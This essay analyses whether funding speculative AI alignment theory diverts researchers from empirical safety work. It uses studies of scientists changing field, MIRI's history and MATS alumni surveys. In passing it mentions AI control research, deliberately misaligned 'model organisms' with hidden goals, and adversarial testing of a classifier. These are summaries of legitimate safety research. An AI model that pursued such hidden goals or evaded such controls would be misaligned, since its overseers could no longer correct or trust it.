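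Some people trained in pure mathematics have moved successfully into empirical work. One participant in the 2022 discussion had a pure mathematics degree and had recently started working on interpretability. He found it had an aesthetic appeal similar to that of pure mathematics, because he could take a model someone else had trained and try to understand it rigorously. He spent most of his time writing code and running experiments, though linear algebra sometimes helped. The original poster had disliked the field, but she looked at two of the papers he suggested and found one "pretty cool" and the other "kind of fun".

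His case disproves any claim that mathematicians in general cannot do empirical work. It is weaker evidence about the typical theorist, because people who expect to do well are more likely to move, and those who fail are less likely to describe it on a forum. He also moved soon after an undergraduate degree, into one of the more mathematical kinds of experimental work, so he is more like the unspecialised student than the professor. The professor would probably face a larger pivot penalty, which is the fall in impact that studies find when scientists move further from their earlier work.

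### Programmes that shape newcomers

The most serious problem with the reply is that a speculative programme can create the specialists who later seem unable to do anything else. MATS introduces its theory track by suggesting that experiments alone may not solve the hardest problems in AI safety, and invites people to work on problems that will still matter when AI is far more capable. An able student who reads this might choose a doctorate in logic over one in machine learning. Five years later, she could truthfully say that she does not want to run experiments and would be bad at them.

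Suppose a programme attracts ten undecided students, four of whom would otherwise have become experimenters. After their doctorates, all ten are committed theorists. A funder who interviews them then will find that none would switch, and will rightly conclude that closing the programme would not help empirical teams. But the programme has diverted four people, and will divert more if it keeps recruiting in the same way. So *a* is zero for a decision about existing staff and 0.4 for a decision about the next group of students.

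Defenders can answer that empirical programmes influence students too, and have much more money and many more places. MATS presents theory as one of seven tracks, including empirical research and policy, so its applicants can see the alternatives. Its theory track looks for evidence that people can already do hard formal work. One mentor describes a good fit as roughly philosophical skill multiplied by mathematical skill, a standard that would exclude many students who would make good experimenters.

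This reply lowers the likely number of diverted students, but not to zero. It is more convincing for a programme that selects people with years of formal training than for one that advertises to first-year students. A student group that presents agent foundations as the only serious work in the field could have a high opportunity cost even if every professional theorist in the field has a low one.

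### "Would not" and "could not"

*p* is near zero for a theorist who could not do useful experiments, and *a* is near zero for one who could but would not. The formula gives the same small loss in both cases, but a funder can do more about unwillingness than about inability. No reasonable salary will make a theorist who lacks the ability useful to an empirical team, so closing her programme would free up only money, support staff and perhaps a supervisor's time.

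The second theorist might reject a job running standard tests but accept one that combines theory with experiments. MATS has a stream on AI systems that prove their outputs correct, where researchers often pair a theorem with an experiment and test their intuitions on leading models or tiny ones. A funder could pay for more projects like this, or for a few months of retraining with a guaranteed return to theory. If the funder cut off her grant without such an offer, she might leave for mathematics, finance or a job at an AI company instead of moving to empirical safety work.

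When a theorist choosing her own career says "I would not do empirical work", she is partly making a decision. A funder can take her preferences as given, but she still has to ask whether she should act on them. Philosophers discuss a similar problem using the example of Professor Procrastinate, who is the best person to review a book but would never write the review if he agreed to. "Possibilists" think he should agree because he could write it, while "actualists" think he should decline because he wouldn't.

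The actualist view is somewhat persuasive in research, where it is hard to do good work for years without being interested in it. One reviewer of *The Field of AI Alignment* argued that people can do great alignment work by following their curiosity and taste, if these are well developed, without aiming directly at a solution. A theorist who forced herself to run experiments might keep her job but produce very little.

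But she may not know how interested she would become. Suppose she is an average theorist who would be 80 per cent as good as a typical experimenter if she came to like the work, but only 30 per cent as good if she stayed bored. At the three-to-one value assumed earlier, a year of experiments would be worth 2.4 in the first case and 0.9 in the second, compared with 1 for a year of theory. If she has a one-in-five chance of coming to like it, a three-month trial would lose at most 0.25 and add an expected 0.28 for each year afterwards. The expected gain would exceed the loss within a year after the trial, provided that a team would take her and that she wouldn't displace someone just as good.

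## What studies of scientists show about changing field

A theorist's guess about how she would fare in another field is weak evidence, and so are a few stories on a forum. Economists have studied this question in other sciences. They have estimated how much money it takes to attract biomedical researchers to a less familiar topic, and measured how the impact of researchers' work changes when they move away from what they know. The first kind of evidence is relevant to *a* in the cost formula, the chance that a theorist would otherwise do empirical work. The second is relevant to *p*, how productive she would be. None of these studies is about AI alignment, so they can only show what is normal among scientists.

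### How much money it takes to change a scientist's topic

*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) estimates how much money it takes to get scientists to change topic, using grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's biomedical research. In the NIH's open competitions, scientists can propose almost anything. The NIH also issues "requests for applications", which set money aside for a particular subject. Staff told Myers that they use these calls to fill gaps in their portfolio, and partly in response to pressure from Congress. After the Zika outbreak of 2016–17, for example, Congress asked for research on the virus, and the NIH included a Zika vaccine in a broader call for countermeasures against dangerous pathogens. A scientist who sees such a call can apply for it or stay on her current topic and enter an open competition, so her choice shows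 what she will accept in return for changing direction.

Myers compared the text of each call with the scientist's earlier publications. He used an algorithm designed to suggest related articles to readers of PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. The algorithm gives two documents a high score when both often use terms that are rare elsewhere.

Myers then estimated how a scientist's chance of applying depends on this similarity and on the money available. Scientists expect a large sum to attract many rivals, which puts some of them off, so a simple comparison understates their interest in money. To correct for this, he first predicted each scientist's chance of applying from similarity and money. For each scientist, he then added up the predictions for everyone else to get the number of rivals she should expect, and estimated how she would respond to more money if that number stayed the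 same.

The data contain about 20 million pairings of a scientist with a call, and only roughly one in 1,800 resulted in an application. In one of several estimates in Myers's online appendix to *The Elasticity of Science*, an extra standard deviation of money raised the chance of applying by 4.1 in 10,000, or by only 2.4 if he ignored competition. An extra standard deviation of similarity raised it by 17.5 in 10,000. Most of the scientists who responded were already very close to the topic. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1 per cent for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

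From these estimates, Myers calculated that the average scientist would need about four times the expected NIH funding to take a project of ordinary similarity to her past work instead of one that was a standard deviation closer. The difference between two such projects can be small. In one of Myers's examples, a team has tested Zika vaccines in rhesus monkeys. The closer project would test a dengue vaccine, and the ordinary one would test a DNA vaccine against an immunodeficiency virus, both in the same species. In the lecture slides *The Economics of Science*, Myers (2024) puts the elasticity at about 0.1, which means that 10 per cent more expected funding shifts a scientist's direction by about 1 per cent.

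The abstract of the 2018 draft, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), said that a shift of one standard deviation required four times the funds, or an extra $1 million a year. The published abstract says only that a small change takes a substantial amount of money, although the appendix still contains the fourfold estimate. Myers also became more favourable to targeted grants. In the draft, the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research looked quite similar, but in the published version Myers concludes that the extra cost of targeted grants may be more than offset because more productive scientists pursue them.

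Scientists who won targeted grants produced at least as many publications from them as winners of open grants did, and Myers found that their change of direction lasted. This is encouraging for a funder who wants to redirect researchers, but the applicants had mostly made short moves that they thought worthwhile. Changing what scientists propose may also be easier than changing what they publish. *Evolution of funding for collaborative health research* (2023), which compares programmes in the European Union and the United States, finds that strategic funding clearly changed which projects won support but had a more moderate effect on the resulting papers. A funder who paid only for empirical alignment research might similarly receive many theoretical projects with an experiment added.

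Agent foundations and lie detection differ much more than two monkey vaccines do. If theorists resemble Myers's scientists, an ordinary grant for experiments would attract very few of them. But theorists have no laboratory equipment to replace, whereas a biomedical scientist who changes topic may have to replace equipment that routinely costs more than $100,000 apiece. Theorists who switch would mostly lose time, standing and enjoyment.

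The scientists Myers studied could also stay where they were, because the open competitions continued. A theorist whose programme closes can't, so Myers's estimates probably overstate how strongly she would resist a move. They still suggest that, if similarity matters much more than money, she would look for the nearest subject with a vacancy. A logician would then be more likely to move to a mathematics or computer science department than to a team that trains language models.

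### Pay, habit and drifting interests

Scientists resist changing field partly because they enjoy their work, and they will give up income for work they enjoy. Scott Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, studied job offers to biologists finishing postdoctoral posts. Some firms let their researchers publish and follow their own questions, and others did not. Comparing average salaries at the two kinds of firm is misleading, because the firms that offer more freedom also tend to want more able scientists, who earn more everywhere.

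Myers's slides give the model that Stern used to deal with this. A scientist of ability γ earns γ in an ordinary job. In a job with scientific freedom, she earns:

γ + γ(φβ − α)

Here α is a scientist's taste for science, β is what science adds to the firm's revenue, and φ is the share of that gain that goes to her. She gives up pay for freedom whenever α is larger than φβ. If α is 0.4 and φβ is 0.15, freedom costs her a quarter of her salary. A scientist who could earn $100,000 in an ordinary job would then earn $75,000 in a free one, while an abler colleague would earn $160,000 in an ordinary job and $120,000 in a free one. If the first takes the ordinary job and the second takes the free one, freedom appears to raise pay by $20,000. Stern avoided this error by comparing different offers to the same person, and found that offers with more scientific freedom paid roughly a fifth to a quarter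 less.

A theorist who turns down a much better-paid job at an AI company is therefore behaving as many scientists do, and a higher salary may not change her mind. The freedom to publish and choose her own questions, which Stern's biologists valued, might do more to persuade her. An employer could offer that freedom in an empirical post, but few junior posts on large safety teams have it, since the team usually has a backlog of experiments for newcomers to run.

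Scientists' interests change over a career even without a special offer. *Quantifying Patterns of Research-Interest Evolution* (Jia, Wang and Szymanski, 2017) used the subject codes on physicists' papers to compare the topics they studied early and late in their careers. Most physicists had changed their interests a little, and the number of physicists fell roughly exponentially as the size of the change increased. They tended to return to subjects they had worked on recently and to move to subjects near their own. A simple random-walk model with these tendencies reproduced the pattern.

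*Balancing Specialization and Adaptation in a Transforming Scientific Landscape* (2023) finds that scientists whose collaborators had more varied expertise changed and diversified their research more, while those with larger networks of collaborators changed less. It also finds that the effort of learning a new subject affects these changes. The paper compares a scientific community's adaptation with optimal transport, a mathematical problem whose classic version is to fill a set of holes from piles of earth with as little carrying as possible. Similarly, scientists have less to learn overall if the people nearest to a growing subject move into it.

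Optimal transport suggests how closing a speculative programme could help empirical work even if none of its members ran an experiment. An agent foundations researcher might take a theory post at ARC. The person who would otherwise have had that post, and who has more practice testing ideas on small networks, might then join an interpretability team. Each person makes a short move, but the empirical team still gains a researcher. Such chains require vacancies along the way, and ARC is too small to take many people.

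Resistance to change also has some benefits for a field. In a model by the economist Daron Acemoglu, which Myers presents in the same slides, scientists divide their effort between a technology they can sell now and one that buyers may want later. Someone who improves the second technology earns nothing from it yet, and another scientist may overtake her before demand arrives, so she spends less time on it than would be best for society. Switching costs, unusual tastes and different beliefs about the future counteract this by keeping some people working on what nobody wants yet. Like Kitcher's model, this gives a field a reason to tolerate some stubborn theorists. This reasoning depends on the neglected subject having a fair chance of becoming useful, which critics of agent foundations doubt.

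### The pivot penalty

Some researchers move a long way regardless, and their work then tends to have less impact. Hill, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology*, measured this across most of science, and *Nature* published the final version in 2025. They gave every paper a score from 0 to 1 for how far each author had moved from her work of the previous three years. The score depends on which journals she cites:

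pivot = 1 − cosine similarity of the two sets of references

Cosine similarity compares the proportions in which two lists draw on the same sources. Suppose that over the past three years a theorist has cited a logic journal 30 times and an algebra journal 40 times. Her new paper cites the logic journal 12 times and a machine-learning journal 16 times. The calculation multiplies the two counts for each journal and adds the results, which gives 30 × 12 = 360, since only the logic journal is on both lists. It then divides this sum by the product of the two lists' lengths, where a length is the square root of the sum of the squared counts. The lengths are 50 and 20, so the similarity is 360/1,000 = 0.36 and the pivot is 1 − 0.36 = 0.64. If her new paper had cited only the machine-learning journal, the pivot would have been 1.

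A pivot of 0.64 is close to normal, since the median for 2020 papers that were not about COVID-19 was 0.60. Scientists often cite journals they have not used recently, so only a score near 1 means that a scientist has stopped drawing on her old literature.

Hill and colleagues counted a paper as high-impact if it was among the 5 per cent most cited in its field and year. They applied this measure to 25.8 million papers published between 1970 and 2015, and a similar one to 1.8 million patents.

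| Comparison | Smallest pivots | Largest pivots |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that were high-impact | 7.4% | 2.2% |
| Chance of high impact, relative to the same researcher's other papers | +2.1 points | −1.8 points |
| Patents that were high-impact | 8.0% | 3.8% |

The gap in the first row could arise because weaker scientists change field more often. The second row compares each researcher's papers with one another, which rules out much of that explanation. The gap shrinks from 5.2 percentage points to 3.9, so about three-quarters of it remains. The penalty also appears in 93 per cent of the 154 fields that Hill and colleagues examined, and it has grown over time in 88 per cent of them.

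Reputation explains only part of the penalty, since readers may ignore a newcomer they have never heard of. The penalty was about 28 per cent less steep when a researcher's papers appeared in the same journal and so presumably reached similar readers. It also appeared among people with no stake in academic reputations. Inventors were 43 per cent less likely to cite the papers with the largest pivots than those with the smallest, and share prices suggest that investors valued high-pivot patents 29 per cent less.

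Hill and colleagues found that the penalty was slightly weaker for early-career researchers, but still strong very early in a career. This doesn't tell us much about an undergraduate choosing between logic and machine learning, because she has no earlier papers to move away from.

Hill and colleagues found that large pivots were even rarer among the top 1 per cent and top 0.1 per cent of papers by citations. This counts against a common hope among defenders of unusual research, that outsiders will fail more often but also make more of the great discoveries. The papers that came from large pivots did combine earlier ideas in unusual ways, but they lacked a grounding in the combinations that specialists already knew to be useful. Earlier research had found that the most successful papers mix a lot of conventional knowledge with a little that is new.

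### When events force researchers to move

People choose when to change topic, and they may do it when their work is already going badly. To allow for this, Hill and colleagues looked at cases where outside events had disrupted the research. In one set of cases, earlier findings turned out to be wrong or unreliable, so researchers had less reason to continue in that direction. These researchers then made unusually large pivots, and their new work still suffered a penalty. Their situation is the study's closest equivalent to that of a theorist who leaves agent foundations because she has lost confidence in it.

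COVID-19 drew researchers to a new subject. Papers about it in 2020 had a median pivot of 0.82, compared with 0.60 for other papers. So scientists will move far from their earlier work when a problem seems urgent enough, which is hard to guess from Myers's results on ordinary grants. This is somewhat encouraging for critics who want more people to treat alignment as an emergency. But Hill and colleagues found that the penalty remained severe during the pandemic, and Times Higher Education's *Scientists face 'pivot penalty' for changing research focus* (2025) reported that even the extreme interest in COVID-19 did not overcome it.

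In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous reviewer praised the study's data but thought the benefits of pivoting needed more attention. The reviewer also suggested that the timing of rewards or changes in what journals prefer might explain part of the result, and questioned the use of journals instead of fields to measure a move. Hill and colleagues had tested some of this, and the penalty persisted when they counted citations over different periods and when they used broader fields in place of journals. It's harder to rule out benefits that citations to the new paper wouldn't reflect, such as better work later on or a method that a newcomer teaches to colleagues.

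Research on the deaths of star scientists gives a more favourable picture of outsiders. *Toward a more scientific science* (2018) reports that after a star dies, people who had not been active in the star's subfield begin to publish there, and their papers are disproportionately likely to be highly cited. The likely reason is that the star's circle had made it hard for outsiders to get resources or a hearing. The two findings are easier to reconcile given who the newcomers were. Myers notes that they came from neighbouring fields, so many of them had probably moved only a short distance, and they chose subfields that had just become more open to their ideas. A theorist who loses her grant may have to move much further, to a team that has no particular need for her.

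### American mathematicians after the Soviet collapse

Soviet mathematicians worked largely apart from the West for decades, and were much stronger in some subjects than in others. After the Soviet Union collapsed at the end of 1991, several hundred of them moved to the United States. American mathematicians in the subjects where the Soviets excelled suddenly faced many new competitors, while those in other subjects faced few.

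George Borjas and Kirk Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, found that after Soviet mathematicians emigrated to the United States, the Americans whose earlier work overlapped most with Soviet research became less productive than their colleagues. These Americans were also more likely to move to a lower-ranked institution or stop publishing. The newcomers did excellent work, but Borjas and Doran found no evidence that it greatly increased the country's total output of mathematics, probably because university posts and journal space grew slowly. Theorists who moved into empirical safety work could displace experimenters in the same way, because supervisors there are scarce.

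In a later paper, *Cognitive Mobility* (2015), Borjas and Doran found that American mathematicians tended to leave the subjects that had received the most émigrés. Competition seems to have mattered more to them than the chance to learn from some of the best people in the world. Enough crowding can therefore lead mathematicians to change subject. But the ones in the study mostly moved to other kinds of mathematics, so the finding is weak evidence of how many would leave for experimental work.

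Prizes can also change what mathematicians work on. In *Prizes and Productivity* (2015), Borjas and Doran compared winners of the Fields Medal with similarly gifted contenders who did not win. Both groups published at similar rates until the award. Afterwards the medallists published less, partly because they spent more time on unfamiliar topics. Jacob Tsimerman's move to AI safety fits that pattern. His new work may take a while to produce anything, and few papers in the meantime would not show that the move was a mistake.

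### How far this applies to alignment

The within-person figures from Hill and colleagues allow a rough estimate of *p*. An average paper has a 5 per cent chance of being high-impact, and a paper with the largest pivot has about a 3.2 per cent chance. If an average theorist suffered the same proportional loss when she turned to experiments, *p* would be about 0.64 (3.2/5). At the three-to-one value assumed earlier, her experiments would do 1.9 times as much good as her theory. The pivot penalty alone is therefore too small to defeat the charge, though defenders of speculative research might cite it.

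However, 0.64 is probably too high, because it covers only finished papers. Hill and colleagues also found that preprints with large pivots were less likely to reach a journal, and people who gave up before writing anything are missing from the data. If the theorist finished only half as many projects while she learnt the work, *p* would fall to 0.32, and her experiments would do slightly less good than her theory. How much researchers produce during a change of field therefore matters at least as much as how good each paper is, and the citation figures do not measure it.

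The loss may also fade over time. Hill and colleagues compared each paper with the author's work from the previous three years, so a theorist who kept running experiments would soon be making small pivots again. They reached similar conclusions when they compared papers with all of an author's earlier work, but how quickly a particular person catches up cannot be determined from an average over single papers.

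Averages also hide large differences in ability. *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (2025), which Myers co-wrote, estimates from a national survey that productivity is very unevenly distributed among researchers. Someone four times as productive as the typical researcher could lose a third of that productivity by changing field and still be well worth hiring. It is uncertain whether someone exceptional at proving theorems would be exceptional at anything else.

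Citations are a poor measure of value to safety because they reflect what other researchers found useful or interesting, and much of the work inside AI companies never appears in a journal. A test that stops a developer from releasing a dangerous model could be extremely valuable and receive no citations. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is among the most influential techniques to come out of alignment research, but Ngo suspects that it did harm. The lower market value of high-pivot patents suggests that the penalty reflects more than academic taste, though investors weren't judging safety either.

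Selection could bias the results in either direction. Scientists who choose to change field often expect to do well, so the typical theorist might do worse than they did if her programme closed and she had to move. But some scientists change field because their old research has run out of ideas, and they might have done badly anywhere. The cases in which earlier findings proved unreliable help with the second problem. They only partly solve the first, because even those researchers could choose what to do next, and none had to join an experimental team.

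Alignment is also much younger than most of the fields in the data. Hill and colleagues think the penalty has grown partly because expertise becomes narrower as knowledge accumulates, and someone entering a young field has less to catch up on. This probably makes the penalty smaller for parts of alignment, particularly agent foundations, where a newcomer could read most of the main work in a few months. The effect is less clear for empirical safety work, which depends on machine learning, itself a large subject. But practical knowledge of machine learning goes out of date so quickly that experienced people also have to keep relearning it, and coding agents can now do much of what a newcomer would once have had to learn. The main analysis covers papers from before 2016, so it doesn't measure how much these tools reduce the penalty.

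The penalty also applies to people who enter speculative alignment research from other fields. Suppose a logician would lose 20 per cent of her productivity by moving to agent foundations and 36 per cent by moving to experiments. She would be only a fifth less productive in experiments than in agent foundations, because she would have to adapt either way. The defence is stronger for someone who has already spent ten years in agent foundations, and for a verification engineer whose safety grant lets her keep doing what she knows. It is weaker for the physicists whom Wentworth wants to recruit for the hardest problems. They would also be outsiders, and large pivots are rare among the most cited papers, so there is little reason to expect that being outsiders would help them.

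## How researchers have moved between areas of AI safety

For alignment, the most direct evidence about researchers changing fields comes from MIRI. Its leaders gave up on one speculative programme in 2020 and parted with their agent foundations team in 2024. Both times, theorists had to find other work, which is the situation critics of speculative research have in mind.

### MIRI's changes of direction

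According to Malo Bourgon's *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024), MIRI's founders set it up in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky decided this assumption was wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003. It concentrated on agent foundations from 2013, on more engineering-heavy alignment research from 2017 to 2020, and on policy and communications from 2023.

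In its agent foundations years, which produced the work that Dewey assessed, MIRI studied how to describe a reasoner that is part of the world it reasons about, is smaller than that world, and has to reason about itself. In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, Nate Soares (2018) called the aim "deconfusion", meaning the ability to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. He wrote that until then, the only way MIRI had known to speed up its research was to hire a rather unusual kind of mathematician.

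The research directions that began in 2017 required different people. Researchers wanted an alternative to gradient descent, the method developers use to adjust a neural network's parameters. The alternative would be transparent and easier to align from the start. They built software to test their intuitions and wrote much of it in Haskell, a programming language with close ties to mathematical logic. Soares expected most outsiders to see no practical use in this work, but he now wanted good engineers from many backgrounds.

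Those engineers were probably more fungible than the mathematicians, because they could already build software. MIRI's more practical phase may therefore have taken more people from empirical safety work than its abstract one did. But there were few empirical teams to join, which limited the loss. Buck Shlegeris, who worked on MIRI's new directions, recalls in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast* that even in 2021 there was little besides MIRI, the newly founded Anthropic, and scattered academics and graduate students.

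In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares reported that the main project begun in 2017 had "largely failed". He did not know whether the cause was the theory, MIRI's execution, or the difficulty of the subject, but progress was too slow for the time he thought was left. Some staff left for different work because MIRI was dropping the research that particularly suited them. Others tried to rescue the project or moved to new experiments and exploration. MIRI did not give their names or numbers.

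After losing confidence in their own research, MIRI's leaders remained pessimistic about most other alignment proposals and expected their next work to differ from what was popular elsewhere. They eventually chose policy. Bourgon writes that they had less hope of a technical solution in time and a little more hope of persuading governments to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. In *Time* magazine, Yudkowsky argued for a worldwide moratorium on large training runs. He and Soares probably would not have joined an empirical team even if MIRI's research programme had closed a few years earlier.

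In a note to Bourgon's update, one colleague at MIRI argued that research was MIRI's greater comparative advantage in the medium to long term and that MIRI should employ more empirical researchers, which is closer to what the critics recommend.

MIRI relied heavily on new staff for its turn to policy. In 2024, Harlan Stewart, a former mathematics and programming instructor who had just joined the communications team, reported that a new governance research team had two members and hoped to have five to eight by the end of the year. MIRI (2024) said in December that it had spent the past year hiring and training. That month, a member of the communications team wrote in reply to a post by Roko on the Effective Altruism Forum that MIRI still did some alignment research, "though much less than before". An organisation can change fields by hiring, even if few of its existing researchers switch.

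### The end of the agent foundations team

In mid-2024, MIRI ended its agent foundations programme, which is the closest thing to a test of what theorists do when their programme closes. MIRI announced in its newsletter that the team, including Scott Garrabrant, would leave at the end of June to work as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky had sponsored the team, but no longer expected this kind of work to produce significant results in time. MIRI's leaders considered giving the team a different focus but decided against it. They didn't say in the newsletter what that focus was or whether the researchers would have accepted it.

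In a comment under the announcement, a supporter of the team described spending several weeks trying to find it a new legal home. The supporter thought this would probably work for most of the members, although they had not agreed on a leader or a shared agenda. Most of them therefore seem to have been looking for a way to keep doing theory.

When Abram Demski wrote *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* in August 2024, he had been out of a job for a little over a month. He had applied for grants and looked for work, but had secured no funding. Several people inside and outside MIRI had told him that he would do better to continue his existing research than to change direction. He planned mainly to continue it, studying when an agent that can modify itself will preserve the properties that make it safe. He also set up a page where readers could pay him directly.

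Demski had a strong reason to consider empirical work, and his advisers had less reason than he did to make his choice look good. His case is good evidence that *a*, the chance of otherwise doing empirical work, can be low for an established theorist, even one without a salary. It is weaker evidence about *p*, how productive he would have been at that work, because neither he nor his advisers tested it. He was also still open to offers, and wrote that how openly he worked might depend on his future employer. Because he was interested in using current AI to speed up safety research, a well-paid post that combined theory and experiments might have changed his plans.

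A comment on *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations?*, a discussion among people who want to strengthen the field, suggests why theorists might resist such a move. Researchers often enjoy coming up with clever ideas, and large language models made years of such ideas about language processing irrelevant. The commenter compared researchers' reaction to this with mathematicians' dislike of the computer proof of the four-colour theorem, which worked through a huge number of cases. People who chose research because they enjoy neat arguments may not want a job where the best next step is often a larger training run.

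### Where other MIRI researchers went

Public statements give the next step of five researchers from MIRI:

| Researcher | Work at MIRI | Next step on record |
|---|---|---|
| Buck Shlegeris | The 2017 directions, and recruitment | Experiments at Redwood Research from mid-2021 |
| Evan Hubinger | Theory about machine-learning systems | Theory and experiments at Anthropic from January 2023 |
| Edward Kmett | Supporting research, much of it in Haskell | Head of software at Groq, a chip company |
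| Abram Demski | Agent foundations | Planned to continue agent foundations independently |
| Scott Garrabrant | Agent foundations | Independent research from mid-2024 |

Two of the five took up experiments, but this doesn't reliably show what share of MIRI's researchers did. MIRI expected to have about 20 researchers in 2020. If that included all five, the share who moved to empirical safety work could be from roughly 10 per cent, if none of the other 15 or so moved, to roughly 85 per cent, if all of them did. Shlegeris and Hubinger are also easy to trace partly because their later work made them prominent. A colleague who tried experiments for a year and then took an ordinary programming job would have had little reason to write about it.

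Kmett is a partial exception. He could clearly write software, but he did not join an empirical safety team. He says in his forum profile that he is trying to make the kind of hardware that already accelerates AI more useful for things people can reason about. He might belong with the researchers whose alternative is neutral for safety or with those whose alternative is harmful, depending on how one judges faster AI hardware.

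In 2018 MIRI adopted a policy of keeping most of its research private, which adds to the uncertainty. Soares expected the policy to make recruitment harder, since MIRI and potential colleagues would have fewer chances to try working together. It probably also made leaving harder, because researchers could show other employers little of their work.

MIRI's applicants seem to have been more mobile than its established theorists. Bourgon writes that MIRI often told researchers and engineers to apply to Redwood if they did not obviously fit MIRI's "far more unusual and constrained research niches". So some people were plausible candidates for both kinds of work. For them, joining MIRI could have had an opportunity cost, even if a theorist with ten years there would not have moved.

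### How long the moves took

Shlegeris made the clearest switch. Redwood Research's *Buck Shlegeris* says that he has a computer science degree and has worked on empirical alignment since mid-2021. He had attended a coding bootcamp at 19, and by 2019 he was spending about half his time at MIRI on recruitment and outreach. He therefore already had programming experience when he moved, and his earlier work had not been purely theoretical.

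Shlegeris's first empirical project still went badly. Redwood tried to build a classifier that would reliably stop a language model from writing story continuations in which somebody was injured. Contractors looked for inputs that fooled the classifier, and the team used those inputs to make it more robust. About six people worked on this at first, and the number grew over six months before falling to four. Their techniques helped somewhat, but the team at first overstated the results and had to publish a correction. Shlegeris now thinks they should have started with a one-month project, which they could have done badly and learned from without losing much time.

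Redwood then put much of its effort into interpretability. Shlegeris favoured this partly because he thought he was unusually good at inventing mathematical concepts, an ability he later decided was "absolutely not the most relevant skill set". He wishes the team had started with simple experiments that nobody had run. His colleague Greenblatt blames poor judgement about what to prioritise and when to give up. Their account supports the doubt that taste in theorems carries over to experiments.

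By late 2023 Redwood had published its first paper on AI control, or the safe use of models that may be misaligned. The project took an average of two or three people about four months, and Shlegeris and Greenblatt both thought it had gone unusually well. It grew out of a question Shlegeris had been asking for years about what a company should do if it had to align powerful AI immediately. His skill at this kind of planning was more useful than his mathematics. But Greenblatt, a strong engineer, did much of the experimental work, so the paper doesn't show that Shlegeris had himself become an expert experimenter.

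About two and a half years passed between the switch and that success. As a rough illustration, a researcher who works at half the normal productivity for two and a half years, and at the normal level after that, would have a *p* of 0.75 over five years but only 0.58 over three. Changing field may not have caused the whole delay, however, since Redwood was a new organisation in a very young area and experienced researchers also have projects that fail.

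Shlegeris also helped other people retrain. In December 2021, Redwood brought about 40 people to Berkeley for three weeks of intensive machine learning training. He thinks many of them, perhaps most, now work on AI safety, but he adds that plenty would have done so anyway. One participant, a successful trader, told the organisers he was very unlikely to leave his job for safety work, but was later doing safety work at an AI company. His case is a reason to be wary of people's predictions about their own careers, though he was not a theorist who disliked experiments.

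Hubinger's move was much smaller, because he was a theorist who already studied machine learning. AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, introduced him as someone who had worked as a software engineer at Google, Yelp and Ripple and designed a programming language. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment*, he said that after his degree he did theoretical research with Christiano at OpenAI and then similar research at MIRI. Perhaps his biggest project at MIRI by 2020 was a comparison of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI, all of them prosaic.

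Hubinger announced in *Why I'm joining Anthropic* (2023) that he was leaving MIRI after three years. He wrote that his beliefs about AI safety had not changed much and that he would divide his time between theory and experiments. He thought being closer to current models would make him better at both. He had already collaborated with Anthropic on a paper, so the company had seen his work.

Within about 18 months he had a team at Anthropic working on model organisms, or deliberately misaligned models. He was still working on the subject of his theory. In the AXRP interview he discussed how training might produce a model that pursues a different goal from the one its developers selected for. Researchers can build a model organism with that fault and test whether further training removes it. This is encouraging for theorists who already work on neural networks, but a decision theorist like Demski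 would have to change both his methods and his subject.

Christiano moved in the opposite direction when he left OpenAI, where he had worked on both reinforcement learning from human feedback and theory, and founded ARC. MIRI's newsletter reported that he became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute in 2024. He has since returned to ARC. Because he had already combined theory with experiments before he founded ARC, his moves are weak evidence of how long a specialist would need to retrain.

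### What fellowships have measured

Tracking everyone who took part in a fellowship could reduce the bias towards famous people. MATS, the mentoring programme discussed earlier, surveyed alumni of its first four cohorts in 2024. Of the 72 who replied, 78 per cent were doing alignment research, either in a job (49 per cent) or independently (29 per cent). Only 1.4 per cent were working on AI capabilities.

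The 72 respondents were 46 per cent of the alumni, so there were about 157 altogether. The true share doing alignment research could be anywhere from about 36 per cent, if none of the others were doing it, to about 90 per cent, if all of them were. The figure for capabilities is even less reliable because it represents one person. Two more alumni who replied late had also gone into capabilities, and including them raises the share to 4.1 per cent.

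Later figures have similar problems. When MATS advertised its ninth cohort, it said that 80 per cent of alumni who finished before 2025 were working on AI safety or security. MATS also published a separate analysis of a 2025 survey with 123 respondents. The table shows 83 to 100 per cent of respondents in each cohort working at AI safety organisations, but the text gives a range of 50 to 80 per cent or more. MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to reply, and treats the results as an upper bound on its impact.

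These surveys suggest that many MATS alumni stay in AI safety, but they do not report how many changed research area. They therefore can't show whether people moved between theoretical and experimental work, for example from agent foundations to lie detection. The surveys also don't compare alumni with similar applicants whom MATS turned down, which would help separate the programme's effect from the ambitions people already had. Fellowships that recruit established researchers from other fields, such as PIBBSS (now Principles of Intelligence), might be better places to look for changes of area.

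Some written answers to the 2024 survey bear more directly on the question. One respondent said that without MATS they would probably have spent more time learning to code, which would not have been useful for ARC but might have been later. They would also have spent some time on agent foundations. Their alternative to one kind of theory was therefore partly preparation for practical work and partly another kind of theory. Another respondent was trying to break neural networks into understandable parts because they thought interpretability had to succeed before agent foundations could properly begin. That person would look like an experimenter in a survey that recorded only research areas, although their ultimate aim was theoretical.

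MATS's selection process gives better evidence of what a theorist would need to get into empirical work. About 2,200 people applied for its tenth cohort, in summer 2026, and about 120 received offers. MATS scored applicants to the empirical track 50 per cent on research skills, 35 per cent on technical execution and 15 per cent on soft skills. Machine-learning engineering made up half of the technical execution score, software engineering 30 per cent and mathematics 20 per cent, so mathematics contributed only 7 per cent of the total. It also multiplied the research score by 0.85 if an applicant's experience was in an adjacent area and by 0.6 if it was in a distant one.

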